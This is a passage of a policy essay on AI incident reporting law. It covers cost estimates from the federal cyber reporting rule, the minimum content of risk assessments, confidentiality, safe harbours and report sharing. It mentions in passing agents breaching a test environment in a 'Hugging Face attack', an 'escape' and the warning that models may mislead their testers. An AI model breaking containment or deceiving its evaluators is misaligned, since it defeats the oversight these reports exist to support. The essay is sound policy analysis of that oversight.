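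According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*, the federal government expected its proposed rule to produce about 210,000 reports, at a total cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to itself. Industry's largest cost was learning what the rule required, followed by preserving data and then reporting. For AI, clear definitions might therefore save companies more than shorter forms would. The government's share suggests that states would also need to pay people to read the reports for them to be useful.

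Companies objected that the broad definition in CISA's cyber incident reporting rule would flood the agency with minor reports, that the rule would collect sensitive information, and that it did too little to align with existing rules. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) reports that the agency took more time over the final rule in response.

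Setting minimum content for risk assessments would reduce developers' incentive to assess as little as possible. A state could require every assessment to cover certain dangers, explain the developer's thresholds and include the strongest evidence against its conclusion. It could also set minimum content for incident reports. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

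A legal minimum can easily become the most that any developer does. A minimum that requires a particular test can create false confidence, because models may mislead their testers, as Matias and Zhang also warn. It seems safer to require developers to answer set questions than to run set tests, since they could then use better methods as researchers develop them.

### Confidentiality and protection

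Confidentiality encourages companies to include details that would embarrass them or help a competitor, and it keeps instructions for an attack from people who would misuse them. But it excludes people who could notice a mistake. Arnold and Llerena write that outside experts were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face attack, and that many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a report confidential while the company fixes the problem, then publish everything except trade secrets and details that are still dangerous. The company would have a reason to claim that much of the report fits those exceptions, so an official should decide what to withhold.

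Even a confidential report can expose a company to penalties. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act gives some companies and people an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. In Europe, companies may also avoid reporting because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. In an article for the legal think tank LawAI, Herbosch says he thinks this may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. He wants stronger incentives for voluntary reporting.

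A safe harbour like the one GovAI suggests could bar a state from using a company's report as evidence against it, provided the company filed the report promptly and in full. But a careless company might then escape punishment by confessing, and its victims might struggle to get compensation. The protection could therefore cover the report but not the underlying facts, which prosecutors and victims could still prove from other evidence. It could also exclude deliberate violations, as the protection for pilots does, and companies that keep reporting the same failure without fixing it. With those limits, some companies would still prefer to say nothing, particularly if they thought nobody else would find out.

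### Updating the rules and sharing the reports

Officials are likely to learn within a few years that some definitions are wrong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a way to adjust thresholds over time, and to replace computing power as the measure if it stops being a good guide. An agency with that authority could respond to a new kind of incident in months, while a legislature might take years. The agency could also cut costs by replacing individual reports on a familiar failure with a yearly count, since Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important to report once experts understand them.

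But developers can't plan as easily if the rules keep changing, and an agency under political pressure could narrow a definition as easily as widen it. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend a narrow power, limited to incident reports and the use of unreleased models. Definitions issued under that power should also be legally binding. LawAI points out that the European Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches are not, so they strongly indicate the regulator's view but don't give developers a firm legal answer.

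Sharing reports costs little compared with producing them. Arnold and Llerena describe sharing as a matter of "return on investment", because a report does little good if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. An emergency office in Illinois may not recognise a new hacking technique that a federal security agency would understand immediately and that Britain's AI Security Institute may already have tested for. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, because these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security.

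Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a record of unfixed weaknesses from all the leading developers would be an attractive target for spies. Companies might write less if a report to a safety office could reach an agency that wants to punish them. Agencies could agree in advance on who may read each report and for what purpose, and remove details the recipient doesn't need. The federal reporting process now in preparation is a chance to settle these rules before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Hoefer thinks a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with. To build one, agencies would need compatible forms, so that three reports of one escape aren't mistaken for three incidents.
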